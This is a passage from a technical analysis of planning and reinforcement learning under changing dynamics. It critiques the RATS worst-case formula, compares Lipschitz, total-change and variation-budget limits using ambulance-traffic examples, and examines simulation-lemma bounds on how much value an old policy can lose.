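The permitted dynamics include infinitely many distributions, but Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula for the minimum at a chance node. The expected reward falls by the full L_R|t − t₀|. For the transition probabilities, one finds the next state with the lowest value and moves probability there:

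p̂ = (1−λ) p_t₀ + λ p_worst,

where p_worst puts all the probability on that worst state, and λ is L_p|t − t₀| divided by W1(p_worst, p_t₀), or 1 if this ratio exceeds 1. In words, the environment goes as far towards certain disaster as the radius allows.

Suppose an ambulance can take the main road or a back road, and each takes two steps. On the main road, the snapshot has it certain to arrive at a depot, in a state worth 8. If the last step goes wrong, it ends up 10 km away in a state worth 3. On the back road it arrives in a state worth 7.5, or at worst 1 km away in a state worth 7.2. A planner that trusts the snapshot takes the main road. Now let L_p be 2 km per step. The first step has a radius of zero, so nothing changes there. For the second step on the main road, λ = 2/10 = 0.2 and the expected next value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. On the back road, the worst outcome is only 1 km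 away, so λ = 1 and the value is 7.2. RATS takes the back road. (The reductions in expected reward are the same for both roads and do not affect the choice.)

RATS lowers the expected reward and shifts the transition probabilities separately. But part of L_R already accounts for the effect of those shifts on the expected reward. RATS can therefore count the same deterioration twice, which makes it more cautious than the limits require.

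### An error in the worst-case formula

The formula finds the minimum in this example because each chance node has only two outcomes. With three, it can be far off. Suppose the main road crosses a bridge just before the depot. If the bridge closes, the ambulance stops 1 km short of the depot, in a state worth 4. The worst next state is still the one 10 km away, worth 3, so the formula again moves 0.2 of the probability there and gives 7. But moving all of the probability to the closed bridge uses only 1 km of the 2 km radius. The remaining 1 km can then move one ninth of the probability from the bridge to the worst state. The true minimum is 8/9 × 4 + 1/9 × 3, or about 3.9.

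The formula always moves probability towards the worst state, even if a nearly-as-bad state is much closer. Under a limit on W1, the opponent should instead compare states by the loss in value per kilometre, which is 4 units for the closed bridge and only 0.5 for the distant place. Lecarpentier and Rachelson derive the formula by noting that p_worst would be the opponent's best choice if there were no limit on W1. They conclude that with the limit, the opponent should move towards p_worst until it reaches the limit. The example shows that this doesn't follow. The formula also takes probability from all the other states in equal proportion, although the opponent may do better to take it from some of them first.

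The formula is correct if the radius is large enough to reach p_worst, or if there are only two next states. Otherwise it gives a permitted distribution that may not be the worst, so the resulting value is either right or too high. An overestimate is dangerous in a method meant to guard against the worst case. A linear program can find the true minimum by choosing how much probability to move from each state to each other state, subject to the limit on total distance. The rest of RATS would stay the same.

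### What RATS ignores about time

A second simplification makes RATS more cautious than it needs to be. The Lipschitz limit requires each snapshot to be close to the one before it, but RATS only requires each to be close enough to the snapshot at t₀. The dynamics may then differ from that snapshot by L_p in one direction at t₀ + 1 and by 2 L_p in the opposite direction at t₀ + 2. The limit forbids such a jump of 3 L_p in a single step.

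Lecarpentier and Rachelson make this relaxation because the full problem is hard. If every snapshot depends on the one before, the opponent can't choose the worst dynamics at one node without considering what this allows at others. Without that dependence, one can compute the values node by node from the end of the tree, as Lecarpentier explains, citing a result of Iyengar (2005). Work on time-constrained robust MDPs, where policies are trained against gradual change, keeps the step-to-step limit.

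The relaxation makes a difference only if the agent might take the same action in the same state at different times. Suppose the ambulance only drives forward, so it reaches each stretch of road at one known time. The opponent can then blend the snapshot into the worst distribution for that stretch in equal steps, none larger than L_p, and finish exactly when the ambulance gets there. If the ambulance can also wait and take the same road later, RATS may assume that the road is bad at both times even though no permitted drift could make it so. Lecarpentier does not quantify this gap and expects that a general bound on it would be too loose to be useful.

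RATS can therefore be too pessimistic because of the relaxation, or too optimistic because of the formula. Lecarpentier and Rachelson claim that a deep enough tree gives the policy with the best worst case under any evolution of the environment. This holds only if RATS computes an exact minimum at every chance node, and either uses the step-to-step limit or is applied to a problem where the relaxation makes no difference.

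### The cost of the search

The tree grows very quickly. The running time over B decisions is of order

B |S|^1.5 |A| (|S||A|)^d,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and d is the depth. For the Frozen Lake with 9 states and 4 actions, a tree of depth 6 can have 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, end nodes for each decision. One more level multiplies this by 36. The count is lower if only a few next states are possible after each action, but it still grows exponentially with the depth.

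A shallow search tree relies on the value estimates at its leaves. Lecarpentier and Rachelson prove that if these estimates are wrong by at most δ, the values at the root of a tree of depth d are wrong by at most γ^d δ. A planner with no prior knowledge can set every estimate to zero. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error at depth 6 is then at most 0.9⁶/0.1 = 5.3, compared with a largest possible value of 10. Reducing this bound below 0.1 would require a depth of 44.

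As a better estimate, they suggest taking the state's value in the current snapshot under some simple policy and subtracting the most that their bound allows this value to fall by time t. At depth 6, with γ = 0.9 and L_R = 1, this subtracts 60, so the estimate is useful only if L_R is far smaller.

*Act as You Learn* (2024) adapts the approach to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of building the whole tree. As in RATS, chance nodes take a minimum and decision nodes take a maximum, but worst-case sampling replaces the full search. This reduces the computation per decision and lets the search concentrate on promising actions.

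### The Non-Stationary Bridge

Lecarpentier and Rachelson test RATS on one small grid, the Non-Stationary Bridge. The agent starts in the middle and can walk to a goal on the left or right, each with a reward of 1. Some cells are holes with a reward of −1, and the run ends at a goal or in a hole. The right-hand goal is closer, which makes it more attractive at γ = 0.9. Every move succeeds at the start, but as time passes, an agent that tries to move left or right may slip into the cell above or below instead.

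The parameter ε controls which side becomes slippery. At ε = 0 only the left does, at ε = 1 only the right does, and in between both do in proportion. Lecarpentier and Rachelson compare three planners. The first computes the best policy for the current snapshot before each move, and the second is given the exact future changes in the dynamics. The third is RATS with L_p = 1 and a depth of 6. At that depth every branch ends at a goal or in a hole, so the search needs no estimates.

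The table shows Lecarpentier and Rachelson's results. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is here the average return in the worst 5% of runs.

| | ε = 0 (left slippery) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 (right slippery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return, RATS | −0.026 | −0.032 | 0.67 |
| Mean return, snapshot planner | 0.48 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| Mean return, planner that knows the future | 0.47 | −0.077 | 0.66 |
| CVaR, RATS | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.095 |
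| CVaR, snapshot planner | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| CVaR, planner that knows the future | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.033 |

RATS always goes left at the start, and the snapshot planner always goes right. RATS's mean return is about 0.5 lower than the snapshot planner's when the left side becomes slippery, and 1.45 higher when the right side does. As one would hope of a cautious method, RATS has the higher worst mean return over the three settings, at −0.032 against −0.78 for the snapshot planner.

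The advantage is smaller in the worst 5% of runs. RATS has the same CVaR as the planner given the future dynamics at ε = 0.5, and is only 0.09 better than either of the other planners at ε = 0. Each planner had 96 runs, so each CVaR figure averages at most five of them. The small differences in mean return aren't reliable either. The planner given the future dynamics should have the highest mean in every column, but another planner is slightly ahead in each. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error over 96 runs can be up to 0.1, which is larger than any of these leads.

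One of the snapshot planner's results does not fit the description of the grid. At ε = 0 only the left side becomes slippery, so an agent that goes right should reach the goal by the same route every time, and its CVaR should equal its mean. But the planner has a mean of 0.48 and a CVaR of −0.90, the return from falling into a hole on the second move. Either the right side was somewhat slippery too, or the planner did not keep going right.

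It is also unclear how slippery the bridge gets. Lecarpentier and Rachelson write that the probability of reaching the cells above and below rises "symmetrically until reaching 0.45". This most naturally means 0.45 on each side, which leaves 0.1 for the intended cell. But in his thesis, Lecarpentier gives the final probabilities as 0.55 for the intended cell and 0.225 for each of the other two, making 0.45 the total. The L1 distance from the starting dynamics is 1.8 on the first reading and 0.9 on the second.

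On either reading, L_p = 1 is a very loose limit for this grid. Suppose neighbouring cells are 1 apart, and count distance in moves. An agent that tries to go right may end up in the cell to the right, above, below or to the left, or stay where it is. No two of these cells are more than 2 apart, so two steps after the snapshot, when the radius is 2, the ball contains every possible distribution over these outcomes, including one in which the agent is certain to fall. After one step, half of the probability can already move from the intended cell to the one above or below the agent. With straight-line distances, that share is about 0.71, and the ball still contains every distribution after two steps.

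The ball does not restrict the agent to neighbouring cells. The cell directly above the intended one is at distance 1 from it, so after one step all the probability can move there. If that cell is a hole, then in the worst case the agent is certain to fall on its second move.

RATS therefore plans as if any move near a hole could fail completely within two steps. The permitted drift is the same on both sides, so RATS has no information about which bridge will become slippery, and its preference for the left presumably comes from the layout of the holes. The experiment shows what extreme caution achieves on this grid, but it doesn't test whether a realistic limit on drift gives a useful forecast. If the slip rose evenly to 0.45 on each side over the ten steps of the longest run, L_p = 0.18 would be large enough to allow it. The last moves in a tree of depth 6 would then have a radius of 0.9,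 so at most 0.45 of the probability could move to the cells above and below the agent.

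## What each limit allows when congestion appears suddenly

Research on traffic gives some support both to Lecarpentier and Rachelson, who treat congestion as gradual, and to Pettet and colleagues, who treat it as abrupt. The number of cars on a road usually rises gradually, but traffic may slow suddenly. *Cellular automata approach to synchronized traffic flow modelling* (2018) describes traffic breakdown, the change from free flow to dense traffic that still moves, as a sharp fall in speed and an abrupt rise in density. Breakdowns often start at ramps or where a lane ends, and they become more likely as more cars pass. So a gradual rise in traffic can suddenly change an ambulance's travel time.

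### One road with two histories

Divide a road into zones of equal length and take one zone as the unit of distance. Every minute, an ambulance tries to drive into the next zone, and if it fails it stays where it is. At training it succeeds with probability 0.9. Once the road is congested, it succeeds with probability 0.5. The L1 distance between the two distributions is

|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.8.

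Turning one into the other means moving 0.4 of the probability by one zone, so W1 = 0.4.

If traffic breaks down between one step and the next, the chance of success falls by the whole 0.4 in a single step, and L_p must be at least 0.4. If the road instead fills up over 40 steps and the chance of success falls by 0.01 each time, L_p = 0.01 is enough. The total-change limit is η = 0.8 in both cases.

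The table shows the lowest chance of reaching the next zone that each limit permits, starting from the clear road.

| Steps since the road was clear | L_p = 0.4 | L_p = 0.01 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An L_p large enough to allow the breakdown also allows the chance of success to fall to zero three steps later, even though the real chance never falls below 0.5. The smaller L_p matches the gradual history exactly for 40 steps. The real road then stops getting worse, but this L_p allows further decline, including a complete blockage at 90 steps.

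With γ = 0.9, steps at least three ahead carry 73% of the total weight, so a worst-case planner such as RATS that uses L_p = 0.4 would have to allow for a blocked road in most of its plan. With L_p = 0.01, it would have to allow for one only from the 90th step onwards. Those steps carry almost no weight at γ = 0.9, but they still carry 40% at γ = 0.99.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Lecarpentier and Rachelson raised this problem in general terms, writing that L_p has to be quite small for the limit to exclude anything and asking how plausible such a small value is. On this road, L_p would have to be below 0.013 to rule out failure becoming certain within the first 69 steps, the time it takes discounting at γ = 0.99 to halve the value of a reward. Allowing the sudden breakdown requires an L_p about 30 times as large.

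The total-change limit, by contrast, correctly puts the worst case at 0.5 but doesn't indicate when the change happened. Suppose an ambulance tries to advance at each of the 40 steps after the road was clear. It would cover 36 zones on average if the road stayed clear, 27.8 if the road filled up gradually, and 20 if traffic broke down at the first step. All three cases meet the limit η = 0.8.

Pettet and colleagues say that their definition covers both gradual and abrupt change, but that their algorithm handles only abrupt change for now. Keplinger and colleagues accordingly list Pettet's model under "a single discrete change". The algorithm is therefore for a city whose roads have changed once and then stayed the same.

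### What a Lipschitz limit forbids

Lecarpentier and Rachelson work with discrete time steps, where the Lipschitz limit forbids only jumps larger than L_p. Pettet and colleagues object to the limit because it assumes smooth change, but it does so only in continuous time.

On a map with finitely many places, W1 is at most the largest distance between any two of them, so an L_p equal to that distance permits every possible sequence of transition functions.

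An L_p large enough to allow one sudden breakdown also allows a jump of the same size at every step. With L_p = 0.4, the road may alternate between clear and congested every minute all year. The probability may also fall from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and then to 0. Because L_p is a single number for the whole run, it can't limit breakdowns to one a day or require the road to stay the same for hours afterwards.

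In continuous time, a true jump violates the Lipschitz limit for every finite L_p. Suppose the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.5 at exactly eight o'clock. The W1 distance between the dynamics half a second before and half a second after is 0.4, so L_p must be at least 0.4 per second. For moments a tenth of a second apart on either side of the jump, L_p must be at least 4 per second, and this lower bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

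The same thing happens if a city measures its roads more often. Suppose it estimates the chance of reaching the next zone within a minute, and updates this estimate first every minute and then every five seconds. For the sudden breakdown, the smallest possible L_p rises from 0.4 to 4.8 per minute. For the gradual history, it remains 0.01 per minute however often the city measures. A city can therefore test whether a change is gradual by shortening the intervals, since the required L_p should level off if it is.

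Real breakdowns take some time, so L_p would level off for them too, but perhaps at a value too high to be useful. If the change takes ten seconds, L_p has to be 2.4 per minute, and the limit then permits a blocked road after less than half a minute. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Lecarpentier and Rachelson say that their work extends easily to actions of any fixed duration. That works for gradual changes, but for an abrupt change L_p depends on the shortest gap between two decisions with the breakdown in between. A service that sometimes decides twice within a few seconds would therefore need a very large L_p.

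### Limiting speed and distance together

The reviewer who asked about the size of L_p also asked how the model compares with a limit on the total change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson answered that under such a limit the dynamics cannot get far from the current snapshot, whereas under theirs they can get arbitrarily far, but slowly. They consider both assumptions reasonable in practice, and they suggest combining them by adding a constant cap C to the search. The permitted distance from the snapshot at time t₀ is then

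min(L_p |t − t₀|, C).

With C = 0.4, this works well for both histories of the road. If L_p = 0.01, the worst case falls gradually to 0.5 at step 40 and stays there. If L_p = 0.4, it falls to 0.5 after one step and stays there. Neither value of L_p permits a blocked road, and the two histories remain distinct.

But the agent takes a new snapshot before every decision, and the cap then applies to changes from that snapshot. After the breakdown, the snapshot has a success chance of 0.5, and dynamics within 0.4 of it include a success chance as low as 0.1. If the city knows that the road's success chance never falls below 0.5, a planner that uses only the latest snapshot ignores this knowledge.

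One can avoid this by also measuring the distance from the training dynamics, as Pettet and colleagues do. The agent would then consider only dynamics within 0.4 of both the snapshot and the training dynamics, which leaves success chances from 0.5 to 0.9. But someone has to know a limit for the whole run, not just for the next few steps.

### When the jam is part of the state

A sudden jam can occur without any change in the dynamics. If the state records whether the road is clear or jammed, a jam is an ordinary random event, like a new emergency call. A policy can then prescribe one action for the clear road and another for the jammed one.

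The transition function still changes over the morning, because breakdowns become more likely as traffic gets heavier. Suppose the chance of a breakdown in the next minute rises from 0 at seven o'clock to 0.02 at eight. The transition probabilities from the clear-road state then change by an L1 distance of 0.04 in an hour, although the breakdown itself may take less than a minute. With this choice of state, Lecarpentier and Rachelson would be right to call congestion a gradual change, even if every jam forms suddenly.

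Modelling each road as clear or jammed makes the model large, because 20 roads have about a million combinations. Somebody also has to think of the jam before training, but Pettet and colleagues write about "unexpected congestion". A policy trained without jams has not learned how to respond to them.

In another case, the designers anticipated jams but the agent can't observe them. Researchers model this as a hidden-mode MDP, in which a hidden variable determines which of several stationary MDPs currently applies. Lecarpentier and Rachelson class this work with abrupt change and contrast it with their own. The example road would have two modes, with success chances of 0.9 and 0.5. If both modes are known, no limit on the size of the change is necessary, but the agent has to work out from its own progress which mode it is in.

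### When every outcome changes

L1 is useful for measuring the breakdown because the ambulance has the same two possible outcomes before and after. But suppose the next state records the arrival time, and a drive that always took 5 minutes now always takes 7. The L1 distance is 2, while W1 is 2 minutes. To allow this change, the city has to set η = 2, which permits any delay, whereas a W1 limit of 2 minutes excludes a delay of an hour.

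L1 becomes more informative when travel times vary. Suppose the drive used to take any whole number of minutes from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and congestion adds 2 minutes, making the range 3 to 12. Eight of the ten old travel times are still possible and just as likely as before, so the L1 distance is only 0.4, while W1 is still 2 minutes. L1 therefore depends on the size of the delay relative to the usual variation, and the same delay produces a larger L1 distance on a more predictable road.

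Both distances also depend on how precisely the state records arrival time. If it records only whether the ambulance arrives within ten minutes, the change from 5 to 7 minutes doesn't affect the transition probabilities, so both distances are 0. A change from 9 to 11 minutes would then give the largest possible L1 distance.

A NeurIPS reviewer thought total variation might suit discrete environments better than W1. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept total variation for state spaces without a natural distance, but point out that many discrete spaces have one, including the grids in their experiments. They argue that if a planner ignores this distance, the worst case may be physically absurd, such as a right turn from a street in Montreal ending on a street in Vancouver.

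On the example road, η = 0.8 allows 0.4 of the probability to move from the next zone to any other zone, however distant. A limit of 0.4 on W1 allows all of that probability to move one zone, but at most 0.04 to move ten zones. The table above therefore makes the total-change limit look slightly better than it is, because it shows the chance of success but not where the ambulance may end up when it fails.

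### Converting one limit into the other

The two inequalities of Gibbs and Su also convert one limit into the other, and the picture of moving sand explains both. The share of probability that has to move is L1/2, and no plan needs to carry any of it further than the diameter, the largest distance between two states. Therefore

W1 ≤ diameter × L1 / 2.

In the other direction, every plan has to move at least this share, and at least as far as the smallest distance between two states, which gives

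L1 ≤ 2 × W1 / (smallest distance between states).

For an ambulance that either stays or moves one zone, the smallest and largest distances between states are both 1, so each inequality gives the exact answer. In a city where the furthest zones are 20 apart, η = 0.8 guarantees only that W1 is at most 8 zones. Converting this back gives an L1 distance of at most 16, which is no restriction because the L1 distance between two distributions never exceeds 2. Converting to W1 and back multiplies the bound by the diameter divided by the smallest distance.

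A city that knows only L_p can use the second inequality to choose η. W1 is at most n × L_p after n steps, so if zones are one unit apart, the city can set η = 2 × n × L_p. With L_p = 0.01, η is 0.8 after 40 steps, which matches the gradual history. After 100 steps, η reaches 2 and no longer restricts the transition probabilities.

The conversion from η to L_p is much worse. Transition probabilities at two moments can each be within an L1 distance of 0.8 of those in training and still be 1.6 apart, even if the moments are consecutive. In the city of 20 zones, the inequality then allows a W1 distance of 16 zones in a single step.

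For travel times, the second inequality depends on how precisely the state records them. With whole minutes, a W1 of 2 minutes gives an upper limit of 4 on the L1 distance, which is useless because that distance never exceeds 2. With whole seconds, the upper limit rises to 240. With exact times, two different states can be arbitrarily close, so the inequality gives no upper limit.

Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, shows that the first inequality also holds if the diameter is measured over only the outcomes possible under either distribution. If the ambulance can only stay or move one zone, both before and after the change, this reduces the limit on W1 from 8 zones to 0.4. The city has to know that congestion never makes its ambulances move further, because η alone doesn't guarantee it.

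(Jacobs gives two formulas for this smaller diameter and treats them as equal, but they are not. One is the largest distance from an outcome of the first distribution to an outcome of the second, and the other is the largest distance between any two outcomes of either. Suppose an ambulance was certain to stop at kilometre 5 and now stops at kilometre 0 or 10 with equal probability. The formulas give 5 km and 10 km. The inequality holds with both, and the smaller one gives W1 exactly.)

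### Four limits and four histories

Two other possible limits are the variation budget and a cap on the number of changes. The table shows the smallest value of each limit that covers four possible histories of the same road. In the oscillation, the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over 40 steps and returns to 0.9 over the next 40, and this cycle occurs ten times in a row. In the repeated jumps, traffic breaks down ten times and clears ten times, each time in a single step.

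| History | Total change (η) | Lipschitz (L_p) | Variation budget | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Slow drift over 40 steps | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Slow oscillation, ten cycles | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16 | 800 |
| Repeated jumps, ten jams | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16 | 20 |

According to *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the main advantage of the budget is that it covers both slow and abrupt change. In the table, for example, the jump and the drift both use 0.8, so it's impossible to tell from a budget of 0.8 which of them took place.

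The budget in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares consecutive episodes, as Mao and colleagues' budget does. If each cycle of the oscillation is an episode, this budget falls from 16 to 0.

A cap on the number of changes ignores their size. One permitted change could close the road completely, while the drift counts as 40 changes even though each is only 0.01. The cap is most useful for an agent that keeps learning, because it can collect data undisturbed between changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, prove that in most of the settings they study, regret grows no faster than the smaller of

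√(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Here T is the number of rounds, L is one more than the number of changes, and Δ is the total amount of change. Suppose T is a million and we use the table's budgets for Δ. For the single jump, the first expression is about 1,400 and the second about 9,300, so counting changes gives a much better guarantee. For the slow oscillation they are about 28,300 and 25,200, and the budget is slightly better.

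(The older bound by Jaksch and colleagues grows like L^(1/3) T^(2/3), with L as the number of changes. Ortner and colleagues write that it becomes trivial when L is of order T^(1/3), but the expression only reaches T when L is of order T. With a million steps and 100 changes, it is about 46,000.)

NS-Gym, a toolkit by Keplinger and colleagues, can simulate all four histories because it has separate settings for when a parameter changes and how. Changes can come at every step, at chosen steps, periodically or at random, and their size can follow a budget or a Lipschitz limit. The toolkit can also send the agent the size of each change, measured by default in W1 for probability distributions. An agent on the example road would receive one message of 0.4 for the sudden breakdown and 40 messages of 0.01 for the drift, so it could distinguish them even though η is the same.

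A city can describe its roads much more closely if it can justify two limits at once. A total-change limit of 0.8 together with L_p = 0.01 permits the slow drift but none of the other three histories in the table. A total-change limit of 0.8 with at most one change permits only the single jump. It excludes a blocked road three steps later, which L_p = 0.4 would allow.

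## How much the old policy can lose

A limit on how much the transition probabilities change is useful to the city only if it also limits how much worse the ambulances may perform. The old policy may earn less under the new dynamics than it did in training. It may also earn less than the best policy for the new dynamics, and the city could recover this second loss by retraining. The two losses can differ a lot. If every road becomes equally slow, the old policy's value may fall sharply even though no other policy would do better.

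### From transition probabilities to action values

Theorem 1 of Pettet and colleagues turns the total-change limit η into a limit on action values. Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R and stay the same after the change. Let Q₀ and V₀ be the optimal action values and state values at training, and Q_t and V_t those under the new dynamics. Then, for every state s and action a,

|Q_t(s,a) − Q₀(s,a)| ≤ ε, where ε = γηR/(1−γ)².

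The proof starts by writing each action value as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The immediate rewards are equal, so they cancel:

Q_t(s,a) − Q₀(s,a) = γ Σ [P_t(s'|s,a) V_t(s') − P₀(s'|s,a) V₀(s')].

Adding and subtracting P_t(s'|s,a) V₀(s') splits this into two sums:

γ Σ P_t(s'|s,a) [V_t(s') − V₀(s')] + γ Σ [P_t(s'|s,a) − P₀(s'|s,a)] V₀(s').

Let m be the largest change in any optimal action value. The optimal value of a state is the value of its best action, and the largest of several numbers cannot change by more than m if none of them does. So V_t and V₀ differ by at most m in every state, and the first sum, which is an average of such differences, is at most m. In the second sum, no value exceeds R/(1−γ) in size, and the absolute differences in probability add up to at most η. Therefore

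m ≤ γm + γηR/(1−γ),

and solving for m gives ε.

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice. A single wrong transition can cost the whole remaining value of a state, which is up to R/(1−γ), and the process may take a wrong transition at any step in the future. Pettet and colleagues reach the same formula by induction. They start with a process that ends after one step, where the change makes no difference, and add one step at a time until they have a geometric series. (Readers who check their appendix should know that it uses ε for two things, the final bound and the limit η.)

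### A chain of two states

A small example shows how loose this is. An ambulance earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down, and 0 forever after. During training it never breaks down, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 10. Under the new dynamics it breaks down with probability 0.05 at each step. The L1 distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so η = 0.1. The new value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, which gives V = 1/0.145, or about 6.90, a drop of 3.10.

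Theorem 1 allows a fall of 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 = 9. Half of this comes from treating values as if they could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, although with rewards between 0 and 1 they lie between 0 and 10. Both transition functions sum to 1, so we can subtract any constant from V₀ in the second sum without changing the result. If we subtract the midpoint 5, no value is larger than 5 in size, and the bound drops to 4.5. In general, this version is

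γη × (range of V₀) / (2(1−γ)).

Subtracting 1/2 from every reward and then applying Theorem 1 gives the same improvement. The subtraction lowers every value by 5 both before and after the change, so the differences stay the same, but R is now 1/2. (In a task that ends, one would have to keep subtracting 1/2 at each step after the end.) If rewards already range from −R to R, there is no improvement.

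Pettet and colleagues call their bound "admittedly loose", and at long horizons even a small change in the dynamics makes it useless. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can fall by more than 1/(1−γ), and ε exceeds this once η is larger than (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the least slippery of the changed Frozen Lakes in their main results, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.833, so η = 0.333, and Theorem 1 gives an ε of about 3,300 at γ = 0.99. The only reward there is 1 for reaching the goal, so values lie between 0 and 1. The version of the bound that uses the range of values gives about 16.5, which is still more than any value could fall.

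### The exact worst case

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible bound on how much the value of a fixed policy can change. For rewards between 0 and 1 that stay the same, it is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η/2)).

On the chain this is 10 − 1/0.145 = 3.10, which is exactly the actual fall. This is no coincidence, because they use the same two-state chain to prove that nobody can improve the bound. (Their full formula also allows rewards to change.)

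Suppose the ambulance service runs the same policy from the same starting state under the old and the new dynamics. The proof tracks how much probability the two distributions over states share. After one step they share at least 1 − η/2, since total variation is half the L1 distance. At each later step they keep at least that fraction of what they still share, so after t steps they share at least (1 − η/2)^t. Only the probability they don't share can make the expected rewards differ, by at most 1 per unit of probability. The fall in value is therefore at most the sum of γ^t [1 − (1 − η/2)^t] over all steps, which is the formula above.

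Theorem 1 instead allows the same amount of probability to move to the wrong states at every step, however much has already moved. Lobel and Parr point out that an L1 distance that grows by η at each step soon passes the maximum of 2, which happens after 20 steps when η = 0.1. On the chain, an ambulance that has broken down cannot break down again, so part of any increase in the breakdown probability applies to ambulances that would have broken down anyway. Doubling η therefore less than doubles the fall in value.

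| η | Breakdown probability | Actual fall in value | Bound from the range of values | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.74 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.83 | 36 | 72 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.00 | 90 | 180 |

The actual fall equals Lobel and Parr's bound in every row. The bound from the range of values is larger by a factor of 1 + γη/(2(1−γ)), which is close to 1 when η is small compared with 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the factor is almost 6. The value falls from 100 to 16.8, a loss of 83.2, while the bound from the range is 495.

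Lobel and Parr also describe η as a change to the discount factor. Discounting at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a 0.1 chance at each step that all rewards end. A breakdown probability of 0.05 raises this chance to 0.145, so the effective horizon shrinks from 10 steps to 6.9.

The same way of counting gives a useful bound for the Frozen Lake. Suppose the old policy reaches the goal in four moves when the ice has good grip. With η = 0.333, each move goes as planned with probability at least 0.833, so all four do with probability at least 0.48. The chance of reaching the goal can therefore fall by at most 0.52, whereas the bound from Theorem 1 is about 3,300.

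### The simulation lemma

Theorem 1 is a version of a much older result, the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr trace it to Kearns and Singh (2002), who studied how a learner should explore. The learner builds a model of its environment from data, and the lemma bounds the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value, given the errors in the model. When rewards stay the same, the lemma's usual form is the bound from the range of values, γη/(2(1−γ)²). Kearns and Singh limited the error in each transition probability separately, and Kakade and colleagues (2003) replaced this with a limit on the L1 distance.

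The lemma applies whether the two MDPs are a model and reality or the same city before and after a change. It compares the values of one policy in both MDPs, while Theorem 1 compares the optimal values, which may belong to two different policies. The same bound holds for both comparisons. If the old optimal policy loses at most ε in value under the new dynamics, the new optimal value is at most ε below the old one. The same argument with old and new exchanged gives the bound in the other direction.

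Csáji and Monostori published the formula of Theorem 1 in 2008. Their Theorem 11 states it for optimal state values, with costs in place of rewards, and a lemma extends it to action values. They also note that it holds for any fixed policy. They wanted to improve a bound by Kalmár and colleagues (1998), which multiplies the largest change in any single transition probability by the number of states n. Suppose that in a model with 1,000 states, one action always led to one state and now always leads to another. The older bound multiplies γR/(1−γ)² by 1,000, and Theorem 11 multiplies it by 2.

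A companion theorem shows that changing every reward by at most δ changes optimal values by at most δ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 therefore lowers value by at most 1, while an L1 error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities may lower it by 3.10 on the chain. Csáji and Monostori found a similar difference when they tested a learning program that had to find a goal and avoid mines on random 100-cell grids. Its average cost was −55.5 in fixed grids (a negative cost is a gain). When costs varied by up to 100, the size of the prize for reaching the goal, the average was −6.8. When the chance of moving in a random direction varied between 0 and 1, it rose to 46.0. These results fit the two theorems, but the program kept learning throughout, so they do not measure what a fixed old policy would lose.

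*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that the usual lemma's dependence on the horizon and the error is "structurally tight". This is correct only for small errors. Lobel and Parr show that the lemma's bound is the best linear approximation to the true worst case as the error goes to zero, but is far too high for larger errors or long horizons.

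### Where the old policy goes

All of these bounds use the largest change over every state and action, even if the policy rarely goes where it occurs. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses an average instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, the change in the value of a fixed policy is at most

2γ/(1−γ)² × (average total variation over the states and actions the policy visits),

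where the average gives less weight to later visits, in line with the discount factor. The average may come from either of the two MDPs, so the city can take it from training, before it has run the policy on the changed roads.

Suppose the closed bridge accounts for 1% of the policy's discounted visits in training and nothing else has changed. The total variation is 1 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere, so its average over those visits is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the value can fall by at most 180 × 0.01 = 1.8. In Theorem 1, η must be 2, which gives a bound of 180.

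This helps with the fall in the old policy's own value, but not with its loss compared with the best new policy. For example, if a new bridge opens on a route that the old policy never takes, the old policy earns the same as before. A new policy might use the bridge every day and do much better, but the old policy's visits don't show how much better.

### The loss against the best new policy

To limit this loss, let π₀ be the old policy and π_t the best policy for the new dynamics. Write V₀ and V_t with a policy as superscript for that policy's value at training and now. The loss is then

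V_t^{π_t} − V_t^{π₀} = (V_t^{π_t} − V₀^{π_t}) + (V₀^{π_t} − V₀^{π₀}) + (V₀^{π₀} − V_t^{π₀}).

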